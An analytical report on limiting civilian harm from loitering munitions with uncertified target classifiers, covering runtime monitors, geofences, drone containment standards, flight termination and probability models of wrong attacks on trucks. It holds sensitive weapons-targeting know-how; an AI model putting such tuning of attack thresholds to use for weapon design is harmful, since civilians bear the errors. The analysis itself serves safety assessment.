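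A designer could get round this by defining safety narrowly. If the only limits were the area, the deadline and the number of attacks, the munition might be fully covered, yet it could kill a truck driver without breaking any of them. F3269 guards against this by having designers first assess what harm a failure of the untrusted component could cause. For a target classifier, that harm is most obviously an attack on the wrong target. Limits that don't address such attacks may still be useful, but they don't control the hazard that made the classifier untrustworthy.

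### How much proof the component still needs

Aviation grades assurance on a scale from A to E, and a component without a monitor has to meet the full level for its function. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that if a function requires level A, designers can build the monitor and the fallback to level A and the complex component only to level C. Nagarajan and colleagues likewise require the trusted parts to meet the function's full level.

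The monitor therefore reduces the burden of proof on the component without removing it. According to Fenn and colleagues, current practice allows the reduction to level C only if the component really reaches level C, the monitor correctly detects all of the component's failures under all operating conditions, and no failure of the component can disable the monitor. They think engineers can protect the monitor by keeping it separate from the component, but they doubt that anyone can yet bring a learned component to level C or detect all its failures.

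F3269 is more permissive. It accepts components that have not been through any recognised assurance process, and sets no minimum level of assurance for them. But ASTM also warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed component, and Hobbs, Mote and colleagues say that it cannot replace having some confidence in the component. The sources disagree on how much evidence the component needs, but none recommends using a component without any.

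Aviation's draft machine-learning standard should cover level C, so aircraft makers may soon have a recognised way to meet that requirement. An army that developed a target classifier the same way would still lack a monitor that detects wrong targets.

Fenn and colleagues note that the aviation rules also let a project count the same protection only once. If the project has already used it to lower the requirement for the whole aircraft, it cannot use it again to lower the requirement for a component inside. By analogy, an army that approved a mission with a weaker classifier because the area was small could not cite the small area again when it approved the classifier.

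### Monitors that need to see the target

A monitor needs only position and a map to enforce a geofence. To catch wrong targets, it would have to observe the vehicle, and Fenn and colleagues find problems with every way of doing this.

If the monitor receives only the component's output, it gets the same message, "target at this spot", whether the classifier has found a radar or a truck. If it receives the same camera picture as the classifier, the same shadow or camouflage net may fool both. A separate sensor avoids that, but Jha, Rushby and Shankar objected in 2020 that the main system will surely have better perception than its monitor. They prefer a monitor that builds its own model of the surroundings from the same inputs as the main system.

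In each case, some component has to interpret the sensor data. If that component is itself learned, as many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are, the engineer has to show that a second learned component is reliable to vouch for the first. Fenn and colleagues call this a circularity because assuring perception already requires assured perception.

A second classifier could still help, depending on how often both make the same mistake. Suppose that two classifiers each have the 2.5 percent false-positive rate from the example by Kish and colleagues, and the munition attacks only if both agree. If their errors are independent, the joint rate is:

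0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625

If two classifiers each mistake 2.5 percent of trucks for targets, and their errors are independent, both will be fooled by one truck in 1,600. If half of the trucks that fool the first classifier also fool the second, the joint rate is one in 80, which is 20 times as high. Testing each classifier separately would not show which rate applies. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend using monitors so that a learned component needs less trust, but they warn against assuming independent failures and want experimental data on the correlation where possible. They also suspect that some vision algorithms cannot be verified, even in principle, against the properties that matter for safety.

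Techniques from civil vehicles do not transfer well either, because the dangerous error is different. In collision avoidance, the worst mistake is usually to miss an obstacle. Fenn and colleagues describe a method that enlarges the box a neural network draws around each detected object, so that the box is sure to contain the whole object. The method cannot correct a detection with no real object behind it. Such an error usually does no harm when it makes an aircraft dodge unnecessarily, but a weapon that detects a nonexistent radar may kill somebody.

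Another example is a drone collision-avoidance system in which neural networks share the work with a conventional lookup table. The table takes over where the networks perform badly, but the system would be safe only if the table were good enough to do the whole job. The networks are used because they save memory and power. Similarly, an army that had a trusted way to recognise radar vehicles could use it directly in the munition and leave out the uncertified classifier.

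### A neural network behind a geofence

Have Leash, a proposed US Air Force test that Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed, illustrates how much protection engineers want around an unproven component even in a trial. A neural network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. A runtime assurance system would change the network's commands as little as possible while keeping the aircraft inside a geofence and away from the leader. A separate monitor would switch the network off if the aircraft exceeded limits on quantities such as speed or roll, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

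The flights would take place by day, in clear weather and with no adversary. The team also planned to test the geofence and collision avoidance with a scripted controller in place of the network, so that a geofence failure would not coincide with unexpected behavior from the network.

The hazard analysis lists five kinds of loss, from a death to a failed mission. It also lists six hazards that could lead to them and fourteen common causes. Losing satellite navigation contributes to three of the hazards, which are coming too close to another aircraft, leaving the permitted airspace and failing to carry out the plan. In the proposed design, the aircraft sends the same position reports to the network, the runtime assurance system, the second monitor and the crew. All the automatic layers could therefore act on the same plausible but false position, though the pilot could still check by looking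 out of the window.

The analysis also produced requirements that a munition's designer could adopt. When the crew sets a new boundary, the system must check that the aircraft is far enough inside it before the fence takes effect. If the runtime assurance system fails, it must report the fault, and control must pass automatically to the pilot. Designers must also set acceptable rates for missing dangerous commands and for overriding safe ones.

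Have Leash was hypothetical, so the study shows what careful engineers would ask for, not how well it works. Even so, the munition compares unfavourably, because it would have no safety pilot and its enemy would try to interfere. When a network flies badly, a monitor can measure the error in the aircraft's path. But a dive at a truck follows the same path as a dive at a radar, so a monitor could not detect a misclassified target from the path.

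### Containment levels for civil drones

European and British authorities already approve drones that lack traditional certification, using the specific operations risk assessment (SORA). The current EU version, in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), sets a target of fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. Operators must provide more evidence as the risk rises, so they have to prove far more to fly over a large city than to fly the same drone at a protected test range.

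One step in the method sets requirements for containment. *SORA Containment Risk Assessment*, from the Swiss aviation authority FOCA, explains that this step deals with the risk beyond the area where the drone is supposed to fly, because the rest of the assessment concentrates on that area. The required level of containment depends on the drone, the assurance level of the operation and the people nearby.

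The current British figures are in the UK CAA's *COR*, its list of containment requirements:

| Level | Leaving the permitted volume | Leaving the safety buffer on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Less than once in 1,000 flight hours, or no probable single failure may cause it | No separate requirement |
| Medium | Same as low | No single failure may cause it, and software whose errors could directly cause it must meet an accepted standard |
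| High | Less than once in 10,000 flight hours, or no remote single failure may cause it | Same as medium, with closer checks by the regulator |

A "probable" failure is expected to happen at least once in a drone's life. A "remote" failure is unlikely for any single drone but is expected to happen several times across all drones of the type. At every level, the flight must end immediately if the drone leaves its permitted volume. To meet the buffer requirement, an operator can use an independent flight-termination system, a second emergency flight control system, a tether, or a monitor that responds to critical faults.

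ARPAS-UK's *Probability of a UAS flyaway* (2025) calls a drone a flyaway only if it leaves its volume and its termination mechanism then fails. If a drone left its volume once in 1,000 hours, the mechanism failed one time in ten, and the two failures were independent, flyaways would occur once in 10,000 hours.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe how the German Aerospace Center combined this approach with runtime assurance in a design for a cargo drone. The drone flies over unpopulated land, and if it breaches its geofence, the trusted system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. They also list limits that such a system can enforce: flight time, height, speed, area, and the aircraft's size and weight. Flight time and area are also envelope limits for the munition, but none of the listed limits concerns what the aircraft has recognised on the ground.

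Beyond a certain point, more reliable containment does little to lower the total risk to the truck drivers, because most of the danger is inside the area. By a rough calculation, a munition that just met the low level would leave its area on about one 20-minute flight in 3,000, and one that just met the high level on one in 30,000. In the example by Kish and colleagues, the munition makes a wrong attack on 32 percent of its flights, about 1,000 times as often as it would leave the area at the low level. Jamming could make real failure rates far higher than the civil ones, and EASA's method does not cover security. But even if the munition escaped on one flight in 100, wrong attacks would still be 32 times as frequent.

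EASA excludes the carriage of weapons and explosives from SORA, so the munition could not be approved under it. EASA suggests that such flights may need further evidence, for example that the dangerous cargo stays contained. SORA's figures are therefore only a benchmark for a weapon's fence, which does not have to meet them.

### Flight termination on test ranges

Missile and rocket ranges go further than SORA by routinely flying prototypes that may well go out of control. They rely on a flight-termination system, which can stop the engine or destroy the vehicle if it strays towards people. A safety officer or an independent onboard computer can trigger the system.

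Because so much depends on the termination system, US launch-safety rules have long required a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence where a failure could do the most harm. That allows one failure in 1,000, as in the mines protocol. Engineers rely on duplicate parts, thorough component tests and analysis of how the whole system could fail, because demonstrating this reliability directly would mean destroying thousands of rockets.

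A terminated flight still has to end somewhere acceptable. ARPAS-UK notes that if a termination system with a parachute malfunctions, the drone and its payload can come down in water or on a road. Ranges keep people away from where debris could fall, but their control is not perfect. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues expected that light aircraft not in contact with the test team might appear in the airspace planned for Have Leash, which gave the safety pilot one more task.

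Still, a test range keeps the public outside its boundary, so a prototype that misbehaves inside it mostly destroys equipment. The engagement area over the farmland has truck drivers in it. An army could fit the munition with a termination system of range quality and protect the next village very well, but the drivers would remain exposed to the classifier's errors.

### What a trusted monitor on the munition could check

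The four conditions give different answers for different properties of the same weapon:

| Property | Can a trusted part check it without the classifier? | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Munition's position | Yes, given a source of position that survives jamming | Turn back or disarm |
| Time | Yes, with the munition's own clock | End the search and go to a safe place |
| Number of attacks | Yes, by counting releases | Block the next release |
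| Predicted point of impact | Yes, from the munition's own path during the dive | Break off the dive, if there is enough height |
| Whether the vehicle is a military radar | Only if a separate receiver picks up its signal | Not attacking is available, but nothing reliable triggers it when the radar is silent |
| Whether civilians are beside it | No, because this also requires interpreting a picture | Not attacking is available, but nothing reliable triggers it |

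Engineers could thus build a sound monitor for most of the mission file, but not for what the munition is about to hit or who is next to it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for the British defence laboratory Dstl, divide a monitor around a learned component into guards for its environment, its health and its behaviour. On the munition, these might check that the light is good, the camera works and the flight path stays inside the fence. More monitoring of this kind would not fill the gap, because all three checks could pass while the munition heads for a truck that the classifier has mistaken for a target.

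For the munition, not attacking is usually a safe fallback. The army loses a chance to destroy the radar and still has to bring a warhead down somewhere, but nobody on the farmland is worse off than before the attack began. With a defensive weapon, not firing can be fatal. If a monitor wrongly blocks a ship's automatic gun from firing at an incoming missile, the missile may hit the ship. The basic monitor design assumes, as Fenn and colleagues note, that losing the function matters less than having it act wrongly, but under missile attack either failure can kill people.

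ASTM allows for a fallback that keeps the function running in a reduced form instead of shutting it down. For the ship, this might be a second defence using simpler, proven rules, or a sailor who can override the block. Either would have to act within seconds, and a ship with a reliable second defence would have less need for the uncertified one. Since such weapons mostly operate where there are few civilians, their users can often accept a monitor that rarely blocks an attack.

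The munition over the farmland has the opposite problem. Its fallback is good, but the monitor cannot tell when to use it.

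## How much does a smaller area or a shorter window reduce wrong attacks?

A planner who cannot trust the munition to tell trucks from radars can still send it where it will encounter few trucks. Researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology, a US military graduate school, worked out much of the mathematics for this in the early 2000s. They wanted to avoid both wasting munitions and hitting the wrong people, and their formulas can also be used to calculate the risk to a truck driver.

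### One munition, one radar and scattered trucks

In the simplest version of Kish and colleagues' model, a munition with one warhead sweeps an area without covering any ground twice. The area contains one radar, which is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The false targets form a Poisson field, meaning they lie at random, independently of one another, with a known average number per square kilometre. Nothing on the ground moves. The munition attacks the first object that the classifier labels a target, and that attack ends the mission.

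| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Area searched, in km² | Any, as long as d × A = 25 |
| d | Average number of false targets per km² | Any, as long as d × A = 25 |
| N = d × A | Expected number of false targets in a full sweep | 25 |
| q | Probability that the classifier reports the radar when it meets it | 0.723 |
| p | False-positive rate | 0.0254 |
| c | Quality of the classifier | 100 |
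| m = N × p | Expected number of false alarms if the munition could finish its sweep regardless | 0.636 |

A single curve links the two error rates:

p = q / (c − (c − 1) × q)

The parameter c is the odds that the classifier reports a radar as a target, divided by the odds that it reports a truck as one. If c = 100, the odds are 100 times as high for a radar as for a truck. A classifier with c = 1 would report both as targets equally often, so it would be useless.

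If the munition meets k trucks, it rejects them all with probability (1 − p) to the power k. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, averages this over every k, using the Poisson probabilities as weights. The sum reduces to exp(−m), which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −m. This is the probability that the munition attacks none of the trucks. By the same reasoning, the probability that it completes a fraction s of its sweep without a wrong attack is exp(−m × s).

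To attack the radar, the munition has to reach it without a wrong attack and then recognise it. Since the radar is equally likely to lie at any point of the sweep, the chance is the average of q × exp(−m × s) over all values of s from 0 to 1:

chance of attacking the radar = q × (1 − exp(−m)) / m

The munition attacks nothing only if it misses the radar and also rejects every truck, which happens with probability (1 − q) × exp(−m). All other flights end in a wrong attack:

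chance of a wrong attack = 1 − q × (1 − exp(−m)) / m − (1 − q) × exp(−m)

In the earlier example, with 25 expected false targets and c = 100, the best q is 0.723. The munition then attacks the radar with probability 0.535, attacks a false target with probability 0.318, and attacks nothing with probability 0.147. Capping the probability of attacking a false target at 0.2 lowers the best q to 0.563, the false-positive rate to 1.3 percent, and the probability of attacking the radar to 0.483.

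### Area, density and error rate count only as a product

The area appears in these formulas only as part of m, and m is a product:

m = d × A × p

Halving the area therefore has the same effect as halving the density of false targets or the false-positive rate, provided q stays the same and the radar is still inside the area. Jacques calls d × p the false target attack rate per square kilometre, and reports that earlier analyses found it the most critical factor in the success of such munitions. In his example of a 50 km² search, the chance of success begins to fall rapidly once the rate exceeds 0.01 per km², which corresponds to m = 0.5. An army therefore also has a reason to care about this rate for the sake of its own success.

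Applied to the example at the same classifier setting, the formulas give:

| Case | m | Radar attacked | Wrong attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.636 | 53.5% | 31.8% | 14.7% |
| Area ten times smaller, radar still inside | 0.064 | 70.0% | 4.0% | 26.0% |
| False-positive rate ten times lower, original area | 0.064 | 70.0% | 4.0% | 26.0% |
| Area ten times smaller, radar gone | 0.064 | 0% | 6.2% | 93.8% |

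For the planner, reducing the area is a much easier way to get from 31.8 to 4.0 percent than improving the classifier. To lower the false-positive rate tenfold without missing more radars, engineers would have to raise c from 100 to about 1,020. The planner only has to draw a smaller rectangle on the map, if the intelligence on the radar's position is good enough.

Wrong attacks fall only eightfold when the product falls tenfold, because the single warhead already limited their number in the larger area. When m is small, this effect nearly disappears, and the chance of a wrong attack becomes almost proportional to the area. This chance adds up over many flights, so an army that flew 100 missions like the one in the second row should expect about four wrong attacks.

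The last row matters because a mobile radar may leave before the munition arrives. If it has left, the chance of a wrong attack is 1 − exp(−m), or about 0.062, and there is no chance of a correct one. A radar's presence slightly reduces the risk to the trucks, because a correct attack uses up the warhead. Kish and colleagues also calculated a case with many real targets, in which a full sweep would meet five of them and 50 false ones on average. The best setting in that case gave a 79 percent chance of a correct attack and a 16 percent chance of a wrong one. By contrast, a munition sent after one radar on an old report has at most one real target to find, and may have none.

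Trucks in farmland are mostly on the roads, not spread evenly. Suppose a road and its verges take up a tenth of the engagement area and carry nine tenths of the traffic. Excluding that strip reduces N by 90 percent and leaves 90 percent of the area to search, whereas shrinking the area to a tenth of its size around a crossroads might hardly reduce N. The size of the area is therefore a poor measure of safety on its own, and a planner needs to know where the traffic runs. However, a radar on a truck chassis uses roads too, so the safest area may be the one where the radar is least likely to be.

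### The limit that holds for any classifier

All the percentages so far use a known false-positive rate, which is exactly what an uncertified classifier lacks. But p cannot exceed 1, so m cannot exceed N. However bad the classifier is:

chance of a wrong attack ≤ 1 − exp(−N)

This is the chance that the munition would meet at least one false target in a full sweep. It is almost 100 percent with 25 expected false targets and still 92 percent with 2.5. The reduction to 4 percent in the smaller area came from combining the area limit with a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent, so the planner cannot claim that reduction without evidence for the rate.

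The formula can be turned round to find how empty the area must be:

| Accepted chance of a wrong attack | Largest N with no evidence about p | Largest N if p is at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 0.051 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 22 |

To keep the 20 percent cap from the example without trusting the classifier at all, the planner would have to reduce the expected number of false targets from 25 to 0.22, which at the same density means an area about 112 times smaller. Evidence that p is at most 1 percent would allow a hundred times as many false targets, so even a modest test of the classifier can justify a much larger area, if its sample is fair.

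Without such a test, the planner has to prove that the area is almost empty, which also takes statistics. If observers checked the farmland at the planned hour on 59 separate days and never saw a truck, they could say with 95 percent confidence that a truck is present on fewer than 5 percent of such days. As with the classifier, the claim depends on the sample, and it would fail if the munition flew during the harvest but the observers had watched in winter, or if the fighting had pushed traffic from the main road onto farm tracks.

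The exact form of the bound depends on the Poisson assumption, but for any pattern of traffic, the chance of meeting at least one false target is at most N. A planner who suspects that trucks travel in convoys, or that one truck makes the same trip every morning, can use N as the bound instead. When N is small, this bound is only slightly weaker. At N = 0.1, it is 10 percent instead of 9.5 percent.

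It is also hard to decide what to count in N. N should include every object that could fool the classifier, but nobody can be sure which objects those are if the classifier is untested. It might react to a grain dryer or a barn roof. For the bound to hold without any evidence, the planner has to count everything the munition could strike with unacceptable results, including occupied buildings. In most farmland this number is well above 0.05.

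### What a smaller area costs

The simple model assumes that the radar stays inside the area however small the area becomes. In practice, intelligence gives an estimated position with some error. Kish and colleagues treat this with a circular-normal distribution, in which the radar is most likely to be near the estimated point and becomes steadily less likely further out. With a standard deviation of σ in each direction, a circle of radius R around the estimate contains the radar with probability:

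1 − exp(−R² / (2σ²))

If σ is 1 km, circles with radii of 1, 2 and 3 km contain the radar 39, 86 and 99 percent of the time. The area grows with the square of the radius, so going from 86 to 99 percent more than doubles the area.

Wrong attacks depend on the order of the search as well. In this version of the model, the munition starts at the centre and works outwards, so it covers the likeliest ground first. As an illustration, suppose that there is one false target per km² and that q and p are as in the first example:

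| Radius | Area | Radar inside | Radar attacked | Wrong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 3.1 km² | 39% | 27% | 7% |
| 2 km | 12.6 km² | 86% | 56% | 17% |
| 3 km | 28.3 km² | 99% | 62% | 24% |

Extending the limit from 1 to 2 km adds 29 percentage points of correct attacks and 10 of wrong ones. Extending it from 2 to 3 km adds only 6 points of correct attacks and almost 8 of wrong ones. A planner might reasonably accept the first extension and refuse the second, but someone still has to decide how many wrong attacks on trucks are acceptable for each correct attack on a radar.

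Too large an area can also harm the mission. In one example by Kish and colleagues, the area's radius is ten times the location error and the density of false targets is high. With wrong attacks capped at 20 percent and a constant threshold, the munition attacks the target radar only 5.7 percent of the time, because the classifier has to reject nearly everything. By the same formulas, cutting the radius to twice the location error would raise this to about 55 percent under the same cap. Almost all of the ground removed had false targets on it but virtually no chance of containing the radar.

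The location error grows while the munition is on its way. A radar that drives off at 30 km/h can be anywhere within 5 km after 10 minutes, if the roads and fields allow it, and a circle of that radius covers 79 km². Doubling the delay quadruples the area. A small engagement area therefore works best with a fresh sighting and a short flight. When the sighting is an hour old, an area large enough to still contain the radar also contains many trucks, and the radar has probably left any smaller area.

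### Counting vehicles that arrive

In a model where nothing moves, time matters only because it determines how much ground the munition covers. On real farmland, a longer window also lets more vehicles in. Kish and colleagues allow the rate of encounters to change during the flight, and the formulas then need only the total number expected. For arrivals, this means adding the vehicles already present to those that enter before the window closes:

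N = vehicles present at the start + arrivals per hour × length of the window in hours

Suppose that a small engagement area contains 0.05 civilian vehicles on average when the munition arrives, so that about one flight in 20 finds one there. Two more cross the area every hour. Ten minutes then expose 0.38 vehicles to the munition and an hour exposes 2.05:

| Length of window | Vehicles exposed | Most wrong attacks, any classifier | Most wrong attacks, p = 2.5% |
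|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.08 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 10 minutes | 0.38 | 32% | 1.0% |
| 1 hour | 2.05 | 87% | 5.1% |

The last two columns are upper limits because they assume that the munition inspects every vehicle once and that the radar has gone. A vehicle that crosses one corner of the area in half a minute may never come into the camera's view.

Shortening the window from an hour to 10 minutes cuts the number of exposed vehicles by a factor of 5.3, rather than 6, because a time limit cannot remove the vehicles that were there from the start. If a planner wants to keep wrong attacks below 5 percent without relying on the classifier, the ones already present use up nearly the whole allowance of 0.051 vehicles, which leaves a window of about two seconds. The planner would have to find an emptier area, because a faster munition could not shorten the window enough.

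The choice of hour can matter more than the length of the window. If traffic falls to one vehicle every two hours at night, a 10-minute window adds 0.08 vehicles. If it reaches 12 an hour when the dairy collects its milk, the same window adds two. A daily average would hide this difference. But targets are also harder to identify on camera at night, so a planner who chooses a night window may reduce N and raise p at once.

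A time limit can also encourage wrong attacks near the end of the window. If the threshold may change in flight and the only aim is to hit the radar, the best schedule lowers the threshold as time runs out, because an unused munition is wasted. Under this schedule, the munition attacks almost anything near the end, which Kish and colleagues call a "go for broke" tactic. By Rosario's formula, with c = 100 and an average of 0.5 false targets, it should attack whatever it sees during the last 2 percent of the search, or the last 12 seconds of a 10-minute search. With 25 expected false targets, this final phase is 50 times shorter. The tactic therefore lasts longest in areas with few expected false targets, which are the areas a cautious planner would choose.

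The army loses little by forbidding the munition to change its threshold after launch. In the example with 25 false targets, Kish and colleagues found that the best changing threshold raised the chance of hitting the target by at most 3.4 percent compared with the best constant one. A threshold set before launch and locked can therefore be added to the time limit with little loss in the chance of a hit. A cap on wrong attacks also restricts threshold changes, but the munition can stay within the cap only if its figures for p and N are right.

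### Looking at the same truck again

A loitering munition normally sweeps the same area repeatedly. If its camera covers a strip 300 m wide and it flies at 50 m/s, it can sweep 1 km² in a little over a minute, ignoring turns. In 11 minutes it can view every truck parked there ten times.

The effect depends on why the classifier makes mistakes. If each look has an independent 2 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error in ten looks is:

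1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18

The truck that was 98 percent safe on the first pass is then only 82 percent safe by the end. If the classifier instead responds to something permanent, such as the shape of the truck's body, it makes the same judgement every time. The risk then stays at 2 percent, because the trucks in danger are the same few on every pass.

Most cases probably lie between fully independent and fully repeated errors. In an example from Jacques, three kinds of false target make up 60, 10 and 30 percent of the objects and fool the classifier 5, 10 and 20 percent of the time, so the average error rate is 10 percent. If one munition has wrongly reported an object, the object probably belongs to the most confusing kind, and a second munition will make the same mistake 14.5 percent of the time. If the first munition rejected the object, the second will wrongly report it 9.5 percent of the time.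 Extending the example to ten looks gives at least one false alarm for about 57 percent of the objects, compared with 65 percent if errors were fully independent at the average rate and 10 percent if they were fully repeated.

The same arithmetic applies within a single pass. A truck that stays in view for four seconds appears in 100 frames of an ordinary video. If the classifier got 2 percent of frames wrong and the errors were independent, it would get 87 percent of trucks wrong at least once. The real figure should be much lower because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, but a planner still cannot use an error rate per picture as p, because the formulas need the rate per encounter, over all the looks the munition will take.

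One remedy is for the munition to record the position of each object it rejects and ignore that object from then on. A parked truck is then at risk only on the first look, but if the classifier misses the radar once, the munition will ignore the radar as well. A truck that has moved a few hundred metres would also count as new. Another remedy is to require several reports in a row before an attack, which reduces errors caused by a passing shadow but not those caused by the truck's shape. A time limit helps in both cases because it reduces the number of looks.

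### When the planner's numbers are wrong

Kish and colleagues expected the planner to take the density of false targets from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle, the list of its units and equipment. That list may include decoys and other military vehicles, but it does not include civilian vehicles such as delivery trucks. To estimate wrong attacks on civilians, the planner therefore needs another source for the density of false targets, which is the most important input.

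Rosario sensibly recommends overestimating the density when it is uncertain. The threshold will then be stricter than necessary, and wrong attacks will stay below the cap. For example, suppose a threshold keeps wrong attacks at 20 percent when there are 25 false targets on average. If the average is actually 12.5, wrong attacks fall to 11 percent, and if it is 50, they rise to 35 percent. The stricter threshold makes the munition miss some radars, and the army still has to choose an estimate that the true density will not exceed.

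Rosario also suggests, as an example, requiring c to be at least four times the expected number of false targets. The munition in the first example, with c = 100 and N = 25, just meets this requirement, yet without a cap it makes a wrong attack on 32 percent of its flights. A commander might accept this ratio when searching open desert where the only false targets are enemy decoys, but it would be far too lax around civilian traffic. Like the rest of the model, the requirement also depends on a tested value for c.

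An error in p can matter more than an error in N, especially if mistakes cluster on certain days. Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.5 percent on nine days out of ten and 20 percent on the tenth, when snow changes how the trucks look. The average is 2.45 percent, close to the figure in the example. In the smaller area, with 2.5 expected false targets and no radar, the chance of a wrong attack is about 1 percent on an ordinary day and 39 percent on a snowy one. Ten munitions sent out in the snow would make about four wrong attacks, while a planner who had seen only the average rate would have expected fewer than one.

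In principle, the munition could correct some of these numbers in flight. *Decision Factors for Cooperative Multiple Warhead UAV Target Classification and Attack* (Decker, 2004) examined control that adapts to estimates of the surroundings. If a munition detected more vehicles than expected, it could tighten its threshold or end the mission. A count of vehicles might be good enough for this, and overcounting would make the munition more cautious. But an estimate of how many vehicles the classifier could mistake for targets would depend on the classifier's own output.

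The mathematics has held up well in tests. Rosario reports that a detailed simulation of one munition closely reproduced the calculated results. Another student built a remote-controlled car with a camera that looked for coloured shapes, then fitted the curve relating the two error rates to the car's performance. *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory* (Schulz, 2003) instead used formulas for six arrangements of targets and false targets to check a simulator. These comparisons are good evidence that the formulas follow from their assumptions. But because the researchers chose how to arrange the objects, the tests reveal little about whether trucks in a war zone are randomly located or whether a classifier's mistakes are independent.

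### More warheads and more munitions

*Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (Kish, 2005) extended the analysis to vehicles with several warheads or an unlimited supply. For these, a cap on attacks helps most when the classifier is much worse than expected. Suppose the radar has gone and the weapon sweeps past an average of 25 false targets. With a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent, the cap makes little difference: one warhead leads to an average of 0.47 wrong attacks, two warheads to 0.60, and an unlimited supply to 0.64. If the rate is actually 50 percent, the averages are 1, 2 and 12.5. Unlike limits on area and time, setting the cap requires no estimate of traffic or of the classifier's quality. The cap cannot prevent the first wrong attack, but it guarantees no more attacks than the number of warheads allowed.

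Sending several munitions can undo the benefit of small areas. Jacques describes dividing the total area among the munitions as the easiest way to use more of them. In the example, ten munitions could each search a tenth of the original area. The one whose section holds the radar would make a wrong attack with probability 0.040, and each of the other nine with probability 0.062. Each probability is well below the 0.32 for a single munition searching the whole area, but together the ten would make 0.59 wrong attacks on average. They would also hit the radar more often, 70 percent of the time instead of 54. The trucks are at greater risk because the other nine munitions keep searching after one finds the radar. The planner has to add up the risk over the whole operation, or recall the others after the first success.

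Two munitions can also check each other. In a simulation by Jacques, a pair attacked only when both had reported the same object as a target. With a fairly lethal warhead and a false target attack rate of 0.05 per km², requiring agreement raised the chance of destroying the target from 20 to 49 percent. At a tenth of that rate, it lowered the chance slightly, from 72 to 70 percent, because the second munition sometimes rejected a real target. These figures assume independent errors. With the three kinds of false target described above, both munitions would be wrong about the same object 1.45 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent.

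*Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Dunkel, 2002) reports a similar result with eight munitions, after revising a first set of experiments that had optimised the wrong measures. Sharing the classification made wrong attacks rarer and their rate steadier, but it reduced the number of targets killed when the false target attack rate was below 0.005 per km². Sharing only the attacks is less useful. *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Gillen, 2001) found that it could make up for weak warheads but not for a higher rate of false target attacks. If the first munition mistakes a truck for a target, any others that act on that mistake attack the same truck.

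Jacques recommends that munitions approach from different directions or fly offset paths, so that they are less likely to make the same error. Some shared errors remain, because a truck's folded crane may look like a folded antenna from every side. The method also takes more munitions and more time over the farmland, and another truck may turn in from the road while the second munition approaches.

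## Can a limit on target classes be enforced by the classifier that is in doubt?

The mission file for the farmland permits one target class, the air-defence radar vehicle. The munition checks the area with a satellite receiver, the time window with a clock and the number of attacks with a counter. None of these checks depends on the classifier. The munition has no separate instrument for the class limit, so it compares the classifier's answer with the permitted class. If the classifier mistakes a truck for a radar vehicle, the truck passes this check and the munition attacks it.

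A limit on a system that uses learned software can sometimes be checked without relying on that software. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) studied a system that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the runway's centreline, using a neural network to estimate the distance from camera pictures. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the line, and satellite positioning can measure the true distance without the network. When a weapon's classifier mistakes a truck for a radar, no second measurement is available unless the designers have added one.

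### What deleting a class does

Suppose a classifier knows four classes and reports the one with the highest score. With invented but plausible error rates, its answers might look like this:

| Object | Reported as radar | Reported as tank | Reported as troop carrier | Reported as truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian truck | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 96% |
| Tank | 3% | 90% | 6% | 1% |

If the list permits all three military classes, the munition attacks 99 percent of the tanks it meets and 4 percent of the trucks. If the planner deletes tanks and troop carriers, these figures fall to 3 percent and 2 percent. The deletion prevents attacks on tanks and troop carriers that the classifier identifies correctly, and on trucks that it mistakes for either. It does not prevent attacks on the 2 percent of trucks that the classifier reports as radars, and nobody has established that figure for an uncertified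 classifier.

The planner should keep the deleted classes in the classifier and block them at its output. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) points out that an ordinary classifier has to assign every object to one of the classes it learned. If engineers retrained it on radars and trucks alone, it would have to label every tank as a radar or a truck. A weapon that may attack only radars therefore still needs a classifier trained on many other vehicles, especially civilian ones.

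It also needs good pictures of those vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this with radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. The networks were trained on three quarters of the types at two downward viewing angles, 15 and 60 degrees, and on the remaining quarter only at 15 degrees. When shown that quarter at 60 degrees, they identified 9.0 percent of the images correctly and labelled 89.5 percent as types they had learned at that angle. Random guessing would have put about 75 percent in those types. Networks trained without 60-degree images of any type did better, with 22.4 percent correct. Apparently the first networks had learned to treat the steep view itself as a sign of the types they had seen at that angle.

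An army could easily build the same bias into a target classifier, for example by collecting pictures of enemy radars from every angle but pictures of delivery trucks mostly from the roadside. In a steep dive, the unfamiliar view of a truck could then make the classifier more likely to label it a radar. Shaya's images came from imaging radar, not an ordinary camera, so the size of the effect may differ.

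Shaya's remedy is to compare the known angle of view with the training angles for each candidate class and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large, which does not require a better network. A munition without an analyst could decline to attack. A simple, trusted part can enforce this rule using the munition's height and camera angle. In Shaya's tests, accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees, so the rule would block attacks in the conditions where the class limit is weakest. It would not prevent an attack on a truck that the classifier mistakes for a radar at an angle close to those in the training set.

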